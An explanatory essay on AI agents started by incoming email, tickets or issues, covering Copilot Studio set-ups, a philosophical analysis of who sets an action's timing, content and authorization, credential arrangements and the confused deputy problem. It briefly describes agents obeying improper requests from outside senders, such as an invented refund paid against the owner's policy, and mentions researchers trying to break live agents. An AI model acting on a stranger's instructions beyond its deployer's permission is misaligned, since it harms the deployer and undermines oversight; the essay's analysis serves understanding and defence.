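# Outside senders as initiators of agents triggered by email, chat, support tickets and issues

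## How an incoming message starts an agent

A message-triggered agent is a software system, built around a language model, that starts working whenever a message arrives on a channel it watches, such as an email inbox, a chat room, a support ticket queue or a code repository's issue list. A language model is a program that, on its own, only produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when somebody connects it to tools, which are functions in other software that look up a record, change a file or send an email, and lets it choose and carry out several such steps towards a goal. The deployer is the person or organisation that connects the tools, writes the standing instructions and can switch the system off. An outside sender is anyone who can put a message on the channel but has no administrative authority over the agent. A run is the agent's activity from the message that starts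 it to the last action that follows.

Businesses can already buy products that let an incoming message start an agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They recorded that six, all business platforms (Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit), let a deployed agent respond to an event such as a new email and finish a task with no person involved. The true number is probably higher, because the index also describes agents made with HubSpot's Breeze running automatically on events without approval, but does not include Breeze in the six.

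### One email, from arrival to reply

Microsoft Copilot Studio is a service for building agents with little or no programming. In *Copilot Studio*, Matthew Devaney uses the service to build an agent for an example car dealership, Sunrise Automotive, whose sales inbox receives a customer's questions about car prices and opening hours.

The deployer does most of the work before any customer writes. Devaney gives the agent a Word document of frequently asked questions, a spreadsheet of car models with their list prices and stock, and a tool that searches the spreadsheet. He turns off the settings that would let the agent answer from the web or from the model's general knowledge. He instructs the agent to write concise replies, leave out anything the customer did not ask for, and end with a line stating that an AI sent the response.

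Then he adds the trigger, the rule that starts a run when a given kind of event occurs. His rule fires when a new email arrives in the inbox folder of the sales mailbox. The trigger is ordinary workflow software and doesn't use the language model. Microsoft also offers email triggers that fire only for a particular sender or a particular word in the subject line, but Devaney's has no such filter, so anyone who knows the address can start a run. He also changes a setting so that the rule fires once per email, because otherwise several emails that arrive together may start a single run.

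When the customer's email arrives, the trigger gathers data about it into a payload, which it passes to the agent. The payload holds the sender's address, the recipients, the subject, the time of receipt, whether there are attachments, and the full text. Devaney converts all of this into one string because the agent's message field accepts only text. The customer's words therefore reach the model through the same field that would carry a question typed into a chat window.

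The model now has two texts to work from, the deployer's instructions and the payload. It first generates a tool call, here a small database query naming the car the customer asked about. Devaney instructs it, in the tool's description, to correct the spelling ("chevrolet crze" becomes "Cruze"). In his demonstration the agent calls the spreadsheet tool twice for prices and searches the Word document for the opening hours. The model uses the results to write a reply, and a last step sends it to the customer. The exchange takes a few minutes, and the set-up does not require an employee to read either email.

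The instructions guide the reply but don't determine its exact wording. A reader commenting under Devaney's tutorial noticed that the email the customer received included the phrase "what a thoughtful gift", which had not appeared when Devaney tested the agent in the chat window, and that the closing line about AI was missing. This is one reader's observation of one demonstration, but such variation is to be expected when a model writes the text anew each time. But according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, an agent can take only the actions its author defined in advance, and the model chooses among them and fills in the details.

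### Topic triggers and event triggers

Microsoft clearly distinguishes two ways of starting an agent in Copilot Studio. A topic is a prepared piece of conversation, such as the answer to a question about refunds, and a topic trigger starts it in response to something a user has typed. According to Microsoft's *Using topic triggers*, the default method compares the user's message with a list of phrases. *Mission 04*, a Microsoft training exercise, describes a newer method in which a model picks the topic whose name and description best match the message.

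An event trigger starts the agent when something happens in another system, such as someone creating a file, completing a task or sending an email, or when a set amount of time has passed. According to Microsoft, the trigger registers the event and sends the agent a payload, and the agent then chooses one or more actions based on that payload and its instructions.

The payload can carry instructions as well as data. Microsoft encourages people who build agents to put directions for a specific kind of event in the payload and to keep the agent's general instructions for behaviour that applies to all events. For an agent that checks a customer database, the direction to look for duplicate account names might go in the payload, and the directions for handling duplicates in the general instructions. Microsoft warns that conflicts between the two sets of instructions can cause errors or unexpected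 results. When the event is an email, the payload therefore combines directions the deployer wrote in advance with text written by the sender.

Microsoft's vocabulary leaves out that second author. *Mission 04* explains that event triggers work with "no user message required", and an archived Microsoft release plan contrasts reacting to a newly received email with "relying on end-user input". Yet somebody usually wrote the email because they wanted something. The dealership's customer does not count as a user because they are not in a chat session with the agent, and the software treats their question as a change in the state of a mailbox. Microsoft calls agents that run on event triggers "autonomous". The word fits from the deployer's side, where nobody has to do anything, but it fits badly from the side of the customer, who asked a question and got an answer.

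*ProEvent* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can use ongoing chats to keep a user's timetable up to date, calls an agent "reactive" if it relies on its user's explicit instructions and "proactive" if it perceives and responds to its environment without them. An agent that answers incoming email is both, because it acts without any instruction from the deployer that day and in response to what the sender wrote.

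### Tickets, chat messages and repository issues

Other channels follow the same sequence with different details. In Microsoft's *Mission 10*, another exercise in the same training course, the trigger fires when a new ticket is added to a list of IT support tickets on a company's internal website. The payload contains the submitter's name and email address and the ticket's title, description, priority and number, followed by an instruction to use a particular tool and not to wait for user input. The model then fills in the recipient and text of an email that acknowledges the ticket and promises an answer within three working days. The submitter is a colleague with access to the company's site, and is "outside" only in having no control over the agent. Microsoft's list of possible events also includes a new response to an online form and a new message in Teams, its workplace chat service.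 A form can be open to people the company has never dealt with.

A deployer can also put fixed steps between the message and the model. The agent in *Mission 04* handles job applications, and its trigger fires only for emails with an attachment and the word "Application" in the subject line. Conventional workflow steps check that the attachment is a PDF and store the file in a database along with the sender's address and up to 2,000 characters of the email as a cover letter. The agent receives a prompt only after these steps, and its job is to post a notice for the recruitment team.

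Some services give the agent its own email address. In MindStudio's *Email-Triggered Agents*, any message to the agent's automatically generated address starts a run, though the deployer can restrict the address to authorised senders. Make's *Email-triggered AI agent* has the agent watch an ordinary Gmail account and links each run to the email thread it came from. A correspondent's reply starts a new run, but the model also receives the earlier exchange.

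On GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, the usual incoming message is an issue, a note that reports a bug or asks for a feature. GitHub announced in June 2026 that its coding agent could start by itself when someone opens an issue, when someone proposes a change to the code, or on a schedule (*Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*). The person who sets up the automation writes one prompt, such as an instruction to label each new issue as a bug or an enhancement, and picks the tools the agent may use. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, the feature works only in private and internal repositories. It also ignores events from people who lack permission to change the code, unless the person who set up the automation chooses to allow them. By default, then, strangers can't start GitHub's agent, whereas Devaney's dealership agent is meant to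 serve them.

### The parties

Microsoft calls the deployer the agent's maker or author, while Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, call the deployer the owner and anyone who deals with the agent without administrative authority a non-owner. They ran six agents in a live laboratory environment for two weeks, gave them email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and had twenty researchers try to break them. Owners and non-owners could reach the agents through the same channels. The agents answered routine emails without consulting anyone and passed suspicious ones to their owners over Discord.

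Both the deployer and the model provider, the company that supplies the language model, influence the agent. According to Shapira and colleagues, the provider shapes it through training and system-level constraints, and the owner through instruction files, tool permissions and settings. Often a platform company sits between the provider and the deployer. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent made on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer, in which neither side fully controls or can see what the other has contributed. The platform cannot foresee every use, and the deployer cannot inspect the model's behaviour from the inside.

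An outside sender may know none of this, not even that a machine will handle the message. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents they studied had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, and business platforms generally leave disclosure to the deployer. A run can also affect people who neither sent the message nor set up the agent. A job application may name a referee, and a reply to one customer may reveal something about another.

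With an ordinary chatbot, the user is both the person asking and the principal, meaning the party on whose behalf and under whose authority the agent acts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) includes an email assistant of this kind. The owner of the mailbox might ask it for the status of a project or tell it to answer a particular email with the information the sender wants. The assistant reads what strangers write and may reply to them, but only when its user tells it to. In a message-triggered agent, the asker and the principal are different parties, as when a customer asks and the agent acts for the dealership. When a timer starts the agent, nobody is asking. The agents in *Agents of Chaos*, for example, had a background check that started a turn every 30 minutes by default, whether or not anyone had written to them.

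Who starts a run matters to AI safety because some proposals for safe AI rely on systems that wait for a request. Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique of an AI-safety organisation, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, introduced the idea of "tool AI", a powerful system that people would use as a tool and that would not act on its own. His example, according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the user but does not drive the car. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal for a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals. With Google Maps, the user both asks for the route and decides whether to take it. The dealership's agent also waits for a request, but the request comes from a customer its deployer may never have met,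 and the agent sends the answer itself.

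## Who sets the timing, the content and the authorization of an action

Whether the dealership or its customer started the reply depends on what starting an action means. Researchers who study software agents often treat it as a single thing. For instance, *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar et al., 2025) cites a definition on which an agent shows autonomy when it "independently initiates actions". But starting an action has three components, which are its timing, content and authorization. With a message-triggered agent, one person can set the timing while another sets the content, and the authorization, or power to perform the action, may come from only one of them.

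### A shop's support inbox

An invented online kitchenware shop helps to distinguish timing, content and authorization. Its owner, the deployer, has connected an agent to the support inbox, and every new email triggers it. The agent can look up an order, send an email, and refund an order to the card used to pay for it. The payment software rejects any refund above $100 or above the price of the order. The owner's written instructions are stricter and allow a refund only if the item arrived broken and the customer writes within thirty days of delivery.

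The shop has 2,000 orders on file, each for one item costing $100 or less, with an average price of $50. Buyers received 150 of these orders in the past thirty days. On a Tuesday afternoon, a customer writes that her $38 teapot arrived with a cracked lid. The agent looks up the order, refunds $38 and emails her a short apology.

### Three tests

The test for each component compares what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. Philosophers have used such comparisons, called counterfactuals, to analyse causation at least since 1748, when David Hume described a cause partly as something without which the effect would not have existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, most contemporary versions rely on possible worlds, which are, roughly, complete ways that things could have been. With software, the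 owner can run the comparison by copying the set-up, changing the message and seeing what the agent does.

A sender sets the timing of an action if the action would not have happened at that time without the sender's message. The teapot refund went through at 3:10 because the customer's email arrived at 3:09, so the customer set the timing, even though the owner may have been away.

When an agent runs some time after a message arrives, the sender may determine whether an action happens but not when. Suppose the agent opens the inbox only at nine each morning. Without the customer's email there would have been no refund, but sending it two hours earlier would not have brought the refund forward, because the owner's schedule sets the time. To tell these two influences apart, we can ask what would have happened if the message had been sent at a different hour, not just if it had never been sent.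 If every refund waits for an employee to click a button, the employee sets the time.

The timing test sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose the customer also complained through the shop's web form a minute after sending her email. The email brought about the refund, but without it the form would have produced the same refund at nearly the same time, so the refund didn't strictly depend on the email. The philosopher Maudlin makes the general point with a particle that starts to move. If forces act only at very short range, and only one other particle came close, then the collision moved it. Someone can know this without knowing what would have happened without the collision, since nearby equipment might have been tracking both particles, ready to intervene. An agent's log records which message started which run, so it is the better guide when it disagrees with the counterfactual.

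The test for content is whether a different message would have produced a different action, and the answer depends on which alternative one has in mind. *Explanation and determination* (2011) points out that most or all explanations involve a contrast, a "rather than" that people often leave unspoken. The shop paid $38 rather than $12 because the order record gives that price. It paid a refund rather than only sending an apology because the customer reported a cracked lid. The money went to her card rather than into a voucher because the owner built the tool that way. So the content of even a small refund has several sources, and the customer's message explains only some of the contrasts.

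In some set-ups, the meaning of a message does not affect the timing, content or authorization of the action. If an inbox returns a fixed text, such as "Thank you, we have received your email", then a complaint, a compliment and a blank message all get the same reply. The American philosopher Fred Dretske observed that a soprano's high notes may shatter a glass whatever her words mean. Similarly, an email's arrival triggers the fixed reply regardless of its meaning.

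Whoever authorizes an action is the one whose grant makes it possible and whose revocation would stop it. In the shop, that is the owner, because no email can produce a refund once he disconnects the refund tool. A customer can stop her own refund by writing "never mind" in time, but she only withdraws a request, and the next customer's email still works. Other companies can also block refunds, since the payment company could close the shop's account. It therefore makes sense to look for the nearest grant, the one somebody could withdraw from this agent without affecting the rest of the shop's business. For the teapot refund, that is the owner's grant.

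A grant includes both power and permission, and the test identifies only one of them. The owner has given the agent the power to refund any order on file, up to its price, but permission to refund only broken items reported within thirty days. The payment software enforces the limits on the power, while only the written instructions and the model's tendency to follow them keep the agent within its permission.

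### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske draws a distinction in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that fits this arrangement closely, although his subject was people and animals. He wanted to show how a person's reasons can explain what they do even though nerves and muscles explain it too. The central passage, which *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes at length, compares a thermostat that turns on the furnace because the room has cooled to 68 degrees Fahrenheit with a duke who stands up because the queen has entered. Dretske calls the outside event in each case the triggering cause. It produces an internal state that represents the event (a condition in the thermostat, a belief in the duke), and this state is connected to something that moves.

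But one can also ask why the cold switches on the furnace and not something else. Dretske calls the answer the structuring cause, which explains "why this process rather than some other process is triggered by the external stimulus". He adds that people who ask for somebody's reasons are always looking for a structuring cause. In his later abstract for *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), he defines structuring causes as events that cause a triggering cause to produce its effect. In his example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

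*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) describes a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. A visitor could learn the whole mechanism, from the metal strip that bends in the thermostat to the current that reaches the door's motor, and still want to know why anybody wired a thermostat to a garage door. No amount of detail about the temperature would show whether the purpose was to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke.

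In the shop, the teapot email is a triggering cause, and the owner's work on the inbox weeks earlier is a structuring cause. This distinction fits timing and authorization well. The email explains why the agent acted at 3:10, and the permission the owner granted explains why an email can lead the agent to move money.

Whoever supplies the structuring cause is not always the one who acts, as Dretske's own examples show. When cold weather triggers a furnace, people credit whoever installed and set the thermostat, since the weather has no plans. When a cursor moves, they credit the person holding the mouse, and hardly anybody thinks of the engineers who wrote the program. The person with the mouse supplies only the triggering cause, but the cursor follows their hand point by point, and they know that it will. The two cases differ in whether the triggering cause controls the content of the action.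 A sender who gets a fixed reply is like the weather, while a sender who can get the agent to do one thing or another by choosing their words is closer to the person with the mouse.

A sender can also supply a structuring cause. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that a structuring cause is itself the triggering cause of the wiring. The installer's movements set off the change that left the thermostat connected to the heater. In ordinary software only the deployer can rewire anything, but a sender can rewire an agent that keeps notes between runs. If a customer writes that all future emails about her order should go to her sister, and the agent records this and acts on it next week, her message is part of why later messages have the effects they do. So the triggering and the structuring cause are roles that don't always divide neatly between the sender and the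 deployer.

### Does the deployer originate every action?

The shop's owner intends a type of response, which is to refund broken items reported in time. He had never heard of the customer with the teapot, so he could not have intended to pay her $38 on Tuesday, but she did intend to get that payment. Similarly, someone who opens a bar tab for their guests intends to pay for the guests' drinks, but doesn't intend that a particular guest order a gin and tonic at ten past nine, even though they end up paying for it.

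One can still argue that the person who set up the agent is the origin of that refund and of everything else the agent does. No email would have led to a refund if he had not connected the refund tool, written the instructions and let emails from any address trigger the agent. Removing one email would prevent only one refund, while removing his set-up would prevent them all. He also built the agent to make such refunds, so the customer's email did what he wanted customers' emails to do. It isn't much of an objection that he never thought of her in particular, since people say that someone who sets a mousetrap caught the mouse, even though that person had no particular mouse in mind.

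What he leaves undone may count as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis, the philosopher behind the best-known counterfactual theory, wanted to make room for absences as causes, as when a gardener fails to water the plants and they die. An owner who learns that the agent pays out on flimsy claims, and leaves the refund tool connected, looks a lot like the gardener. But a bare counterfactual test casts the net very wide here. The plants would also have lived if a neighbour had watered them, and the refund would have failed if the payment company had closed the account. The gardener stands out because watering was his job. An argument from omission therefore needs a claim about whose job it was to limit the agent, and the counterfactual alone doesn't supply one. (The law has its own ways of choosing among causes.)

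The case against starts from a complaint about Dretske. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports that many critics thought he had explained why a type of mental state causes one type of bodily motion rather than another, when they wanted to know how such states work in each single case. The shop's set-up has the same limitation. It explains why reports of breakage lead to refunds in this shop, but not why the shop paid $38 at 3:10 that Tuesday. "Because the owner connected a refund tool" would be an equally good answer for every refund the shop has ever made, so it can't explain what is special about any one of them.

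One of Ludwig's objections to Dretske is more serious. He notes that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back, plan revenge, or do any number of other things, depending on my temper and on everything else I believe and want. So the belief can't explain behaviour by having come, in the past, to cause one fixed type of movement. To save the idea, one could define the type as "whatever a belief with that content causes", but then, Ludwig argues, it makes no sense to say that anything recruited the belief to cause a particular type of behaviour.

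The claim that the deployer originates every action runs into the same difficulty once the agent has broad tools. A deployer who sets up a fixed reply has chosen a specific type of action, sending that text. A deployer whose agent can look things up, write freely and pay out money has chosen no such type, because what the agent does with an email depends on the email, the order records, the instructions and the model. Describing the deployer's intention as "whatever the agent does in response to emails" would cover every action, including ones that would horrify him, so it would not identify what he intended.

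The mousetrap is a persuasive example because a mousetrap can do only one thing. If the trap broke the paw of the neighbour's cat, the person would still have set it, but nobody would say they had meant to catch a cat. The deployer's intention covers particular actions he never mentioned, as long as they fall under a type of action he had actually chosen. The teapot refund falls under such a type, and how many other actions do depends on how narrowly he defined it.

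### Five runs compared

The table applies the three tests to five runs. In the fixed reply, the inbox sends everyone the same acknowledgement. In the labelling run, the agent only attaches one of ten labels, such as "delivery" or "complaint", to each email. The refund within policy is the teapot case. In the improper run, a customer who has had an undamaged frying pan for eight months tells the agent to refund it anyway, and the agent pays. In the last run, the owner himself writes to the inbox and tells the agent to refund a particular order.

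| Run | Timing | Content | Authorization | Within a type the owner intended? | Actions reachable when only the message varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed auto-reply | Sender | Owner, who wrote the text | Owner | Yes | 1 |
| Labelling | Sender | Sender's text, within the owner's list of ten | Owner | Yes | 10 |
| Refund within policy | Sender | Sender's report, owner's rule, order record | Owner | Yes | 151 |
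| Improper request obeyed | Sender | Mostly the sender | Owner's power, without his permission | No | Up to about 10 million |
| Message from the owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | Yes, and he intends the particular refund too | Up to about 10 million |

The authorization column hardly changes from row to row because the sender has no power of their own over the shop's accounts. Even in the improper run, the money moves only because the owner connected the tool, and disconnecting it would stop the next such refund. The authorization test alone therefore gives the same answer for a refund the owner would welcome and one he has forbidden. In experiments, agents do sometimes obey improper requests. "The owner authorized it" is then true only in the sense that he gave the agent the power to act, since he did not permit that action.

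The improper run and a run started by the owner can look alike in the log. Both may contain a short instruction to refund a certain order, followed by a refund, and if the text of the emails is identical the model may well handle them identically. The difference is the standing of the person who wrote the email. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* discusses this kind of standing in its criticism of the duke example. A temperature of 68 degrees is a fact whether or not anyone notices it, but a woman is a queen only because others recognise her as one, and a duke who has heard of a rebellion may hesitate before he stands for her. People and institutions also confer the standing of an owner, or of a customer with a claim to a refund, and nobody acquires it by claiming it in writing. The parallel is imperfect because the duke helps to keep the queen a queen by standing for her, while an agent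 that treats a stranger as the owner does not make the stranger the owner.

### Counting the actions a sender can reach

The last column of the table gives a rough measure of the sender's share in the content. The agent's action is *a* = *f*(*m*, *S*, *W*, *r*), where *m* is the message, *S* is the set-up, including the model, the instructions and the tools, *W* is the state of the shop's records, and *r* is chance, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. *N* is the number of different actions that can result from all possible emails when *S*, *W* and *r* are fixed. If *N* is 1, the sender has no say in the content. If *N* is above 1, at least two messages lead to different actions, and the content test comes out in the sender's favour for some alternative.

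The fixed reply gives *N* = 1. Ten labels give *N* = 10 if the model uses all of them. The refund counts cover only the order and the amount, ignore the wording of emails, and assume at most one refund per run. If the agent follows the policy and believes customers who report breakages, a message can lead to a refund on any one of the 150 recent orders or to no refund, so *N* = 151. If the agent will issue any refund the payment software accepts, it can refund any whole number of cents up to the price of any order on file. With 2,000 orders averaging 5,000 cents, that is 10 million possible refunds, plus the option of no refund.

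Numbers of such different sizes are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale. The base-2 logarithm of *N* is the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick out one of the actions. It is zero for the fixed reply, about 3.3 for the labels, 7.2 for refunds within policy, and 23.3 for refunds limited only by the software. The owner's written policy therefore removes about sixteen of the yes-or-no choices that the software alone would leave to the sender, but only as long as the model follows the policy.

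The count leaves out the model's own interpretation. If a customer writes only, "The lid came cracked. Is that normal?", she hasn't asked for money, but the model may treat the email as a request for a refund, as a question about how the shop packs its teapots, or as a reason to ask for a photograph. Running the agent repeatedly with the same message and set-up, so that only *r* varies, shows how much the model adds. If it refunds $38 in seventy runs out of a hundred and asks for a photograph in the other thirty, then neither the customer nor the owner settled whether she got a refund. Changing only the model would show another part of its contribution. The remark about a thoughtful gift in the dealership's reply was a harmless example of what a model can add.

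Lockery and Stich's account of Dretske helps to explain where this contribution comes from. An engineer wires a thermostat with the job of the metal strip in mind. A rat learns to press a lever when a light comes on because the experimenter rewards it for pressing while the light is on, and gradually the internal state that goes with the light comes to cause the pressing. A language model resembles the rat more than the thermostat in this respect, because the link between reading a complaint and offering money comes partly from the training that the model provider carried out before the shop's owner wrote any instructions.

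The count can also mislead because it depends on how finely one distinguishes actions. A vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10<sup>60</sup> sequences of twenty words, so *N* becomes enormous if the wording of replies counts, although nearly all of those sequences are nonsense and many of the rest differ by a word that no one would notice. The count also doesn't reflect the stakes. A sender who can choose between ten labels has more options than one who can choose only between a $100 refund and none, but most shop owners would worry more about the second sender. To weigh the options, one would also need to know how much each would harm the shop or other people.

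A sender may be able to reach an action without being able to choose it deliberately. Suppose the shop's automatic reply contained a discount code calculated from the letters of the incoming email. A customer could reach thousands of codes by changing the message, but couldn't pick a particular one without knowing the formula. Many people who write to a support inbox are in a milder version of this position, since they may not know that an agent will read the email or which tools it has. For them *N* is an upper limit on control. It is closest to the actual level of control for a sender who knows the system well or can try repeatedly and watch the results.

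*N* also compares set-ups, not the sender with the deployer. An email from the owner can reach the same 10 million refunds as an email from a stranger, so *N* is the same for both. But the owner can also change *S*. He can reduce the stranger's number to ten or one by removing a tool or replacing free text with a list, while the stranger can't reduce the owner's number by sending an email.

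## Whose credentials the agent uses when a stranger's message arrives

The customer with the cracked teapot cannot log in to the shop's payment software, but her email led to a payment because the agent used the shop's credentials. A credential, such as a password or the digital key that many services issue after someone signs in, proves to software which account is making a request. The deployer normally signs in to each service before any message arrives, and the platform stores the keys as "connections". In the job application exercise in Microsoft's *Add Event Triggers to act autonomously*, the maker looks for a green check mark beside each connected app before creating the trigger.

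The agent needs stored credentials because nobody is there to sign in when an email starts a run. According to Microsoft, an agent that lacks credentials for an action messages the user to ask for them and cannot continue without a reply. A colleague in a chat window could answer, but a customer who wrote to a sales inbox has no account to sign in with. *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio* concludes that the deployer must set up working credentials for every tool beforehand.

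A sender can reach, at most, what these credentials allow and the agent's tools can also request. Suppose the deployer's account can open 5,000 company files. If the agent's only tool searches one price list, a sender can reach only that file. If the tool accepts any file name, a sender may be able to reach all 5,000, because the model fills in the name after reading the email. Copilot Studio lets a maker fix the value of an input that is always the same, so neither the model nor the sender can choose it.

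### Four kinds of account

In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses the deployer's own account. A sender can then get the agent to do anything its tools allow with the deployer's personal access, which may have grown over years for reasons unrelated to the agent. Emails the agent sends from the deployer's mailbox carry the deployer's name, and the audit log, a service's record of who did what, also names the deployer. *Add Event Triggers*, a copy of a Microsoft training exercise, warns makers that the agent performs all its actions "as you", even when other people are interacting with it.

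Deployers have practical reasons for letting an agent use their own credentials. Duffy (2026), in *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, asked other Microsoft customers how to make his agent use his own connection to ServiceNow, a service that companies use for IT requests, because it had begun asking his colleagues for a connection they didn't have. He considered his own access sufficient because it was read-only. Read-only access prevents people from changing records through the agent, but it doesn't limit what they can read, so his argument is weaker for an inbox open to the public than for a team of colleagues.

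An agent can also use the account of each end user, meaning an employee with whom the maker has shared the agent. This works well in a chat, because the person asking the question is also the person whose access limits the answer. ITWeb's *Who answers for the AI agent your team built last week?* explains that a Copilot Studio agent drawing on SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage for companies, returns only content that the person chatting may open.

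That match disappears when an email starts the run, because the end user is now the employee who receives the email, not the person who sent it. If thirty salespeople each switch on their own copy of an agent, a stranger who emails one of them reaches that salesperson's files through the agent, and the reply goes out under that salesperson's name. The stranger's choice of address therefore determines whose permissions the agent uses.

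Some writers still prefer this arrangement. Neely (2026), in *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)*, praises Scalekit's AgentKit for running each tool call as the person who granted access instead of through a shared service account, because he thinks this keeps authority with a human. He is right that the authority comes from that person. But the person may be asleep when the agent uses it, and the action is then logged under the name of someone who made no decision about it.

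A shared service account belongs to software rather than a person, so it keeps working when an employee leaves. An administrator can give it narrow permissions. But if an agent that answers delivery questions shares the account with a program that pays suppliers, the account needs permission to do both, and only the limits on the agent's tools prevent a customer's email from triggering a supplier payment. The log records both programs under one name. Customers usually see the name of a department, such as "Support".

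An agent with its own account avoids that mixture. In *Autopilots*, Baeke (2026) built one called DocHelper, which summarises documents that colleagues email to it. Microsoft's directory service, Entra, gives such an agent a real user account, with a mailbox, a Teams account and a manager who is responsible for it, so the agent replies from its own address. An administrator must consent to its permissions, such as reading mail. That consent also covers every agent the company later creates from the same template, so they all receive the same basic permissions.

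Nylas, a company that sells email and calendar access to software developers, makes a similar argument for separate accounts. When a scheduling agent uses a person's inbox, its messages come from that person's address and its bookings fill that person's calendar. With its own account, the agent checks only its own calendar. Nylas says the recipient sees a normal reply, with no footer or branding from the service. The recipient may still take the agent for an employee unless the deployer adds a notice or chooses a name that shows it is an agent.

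An agent's own account may also let a sender reach more than the agent's formal permissions suggest. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Autopilot, which it began offering to some American customers in November 2026, starts by consulting thirty days of emails, meetings, chats and files that its user can access. At that stage it sends and changes nothing, but it learns the user's priorities and keeps a memory. A stranger who later writes to it could conceivably get an answer that draws on the user's old emails. Microsoft describes the access of an agent with its own user identity as "persistent, accumulative", in contrast to access on behalf of a user, which lasts only for a request. *A* grows each time a colleague adds the agent to a chat or shares a document with it, even if the agent's settings stay the same.

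| Account the agent uses | Outer limit of *A* | Name on the reply | Name in the service's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own | Everything the deployer may do | Deployer | Deployer |
| End user's | Everything that employee may do | That employee | That employee |
| Shared service account | Everything that any program on the account needs | Often a department | The account, whichever program used it |
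| Agent's own | What administrators granted, plus what colleagues later shared | Agent | Agent |

The name on the reply can also differ from the name in the log. If a company lets an employee's account send mail from a general sales address, the customer sees the sales department, but the mail system's records can still identify the employee.

For messages from strangers, an account that belongs to the agent and has few permissions is the best of these options. The deployer can disable it without disrupting anybody's work, whereas disabling an employee's account stops the employee as well as the agent. The account also remains after the person who set it up leaves. According to ITWeb, a shared agent in Copilot Studio has no owner once its maker leaves and the company deletes the maker's account, until an administrator assigns a new one. In *Delegate shared business processes to agents that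 are more persistent and proactive*, Moore (2026) announced accounts for Copilot Studio agents as a way to build agents that belong to the organisation and remain when individuals move on.

### What Microsoft's event triggers use

The older event triggers in Copilot Studio don't offer this choice. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, as of June 2026, makers could connect a trigger only through their own account. An agent that ran by itself also had to use its maker's credentials for every action that needed authentication. An agent like the dealership's therefore uses its maker's access to watch the inbox, read the spreadsheet and send the reply.

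Copilot Studio displays a warning before a maker publishes such an agent. Microsoft explains that people without authorization of their own might gain access to data and systems "they shouldn't". The warning mentions only "users" of the agent, but it applies at least as strongly to an outsider whose email starts a run. Microsoft advises makers to narrow the events that set off the trigger and to test what information the agent passes on. It gives the example of an agent that copies details from incoming emails into a database, where more people could see a sender's confidential remark than the sender expected.

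In 2025 Microsoft announced a different arrangement, in which a maker would create an agent with a trigger and share it, and each end user would supply their own credentials and switch the agent on. The agent would then work in the background on that user's behalf. Microsoft planned general availability for June 2, 2025, according to the notice reproduced in Ferreira's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation*.

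The feature did not arrive on that date. In July 2025 Microsoft listed it for August, and Kiser's *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* included it among the additions planned for 2026. Microsoft's documentation from May and June 2026 still described only the maker's credentials. A later notice, reproduced by itelio, gave July 30, 2026 as the public preview date. According to the notice, makers can create the new triggers directly in Copilot Studio, while existing triggers that rely on Power Automate, Microsoft's workflow service, continue to work. Microsoft's *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026), a roadmap entry that appears to concern the same feature, gives August 2026 for the preview and January 2027 for general availability.

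The 2025 notice did not describe how Copilot Studio worked in 2025. In late 2026 the maker's credentials remain the rule for the older triggers, and the end user's credentials are an option only in a preview, if Microsoft kept to its latest dates. When an outsider writes in, the new option gives the agent the access of the employee who switched it on instead of the maker's, and neither version uses the outsider's own access.

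Microsoft has been discouraging makers from letting agents run on their credentials. Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) classes maker credentials among "unsafe identities" and describes a check that stops people from sharing agents that rely on them. Microsoft planned to release the check generally in September 2026, a month after a control that lets administrators block maker credentials altogether. According to itelio, once that control is on, makers can add a tool only with user authentication, and the agent asks the user to sign in during the conversation. An email-triggered agent of the older type has no conversation in which a user could sign in, so its authenticated tools will probably stop working if an administrator applies the block. That may be the right result for an inbox that anybody can write to.

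### The confused deputy

The general problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company whose customers ran programs on its computers. One of these programs was a compiler, which translates code that people write into instructions a computer can execute. A customer could name a file for the compiler's debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory.

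One customer named the billing file as the place to write the debugging information. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory. The debugging information overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence from the staff, with "no way to keep them apart". The compiler was supposed to use the licence for its statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging file, but it couldn't specify this to the operating system. This is called the confused deputy problem, with the compiler as the deputy. Someone without the authority to do something gets it done by asking a program that has that authority.

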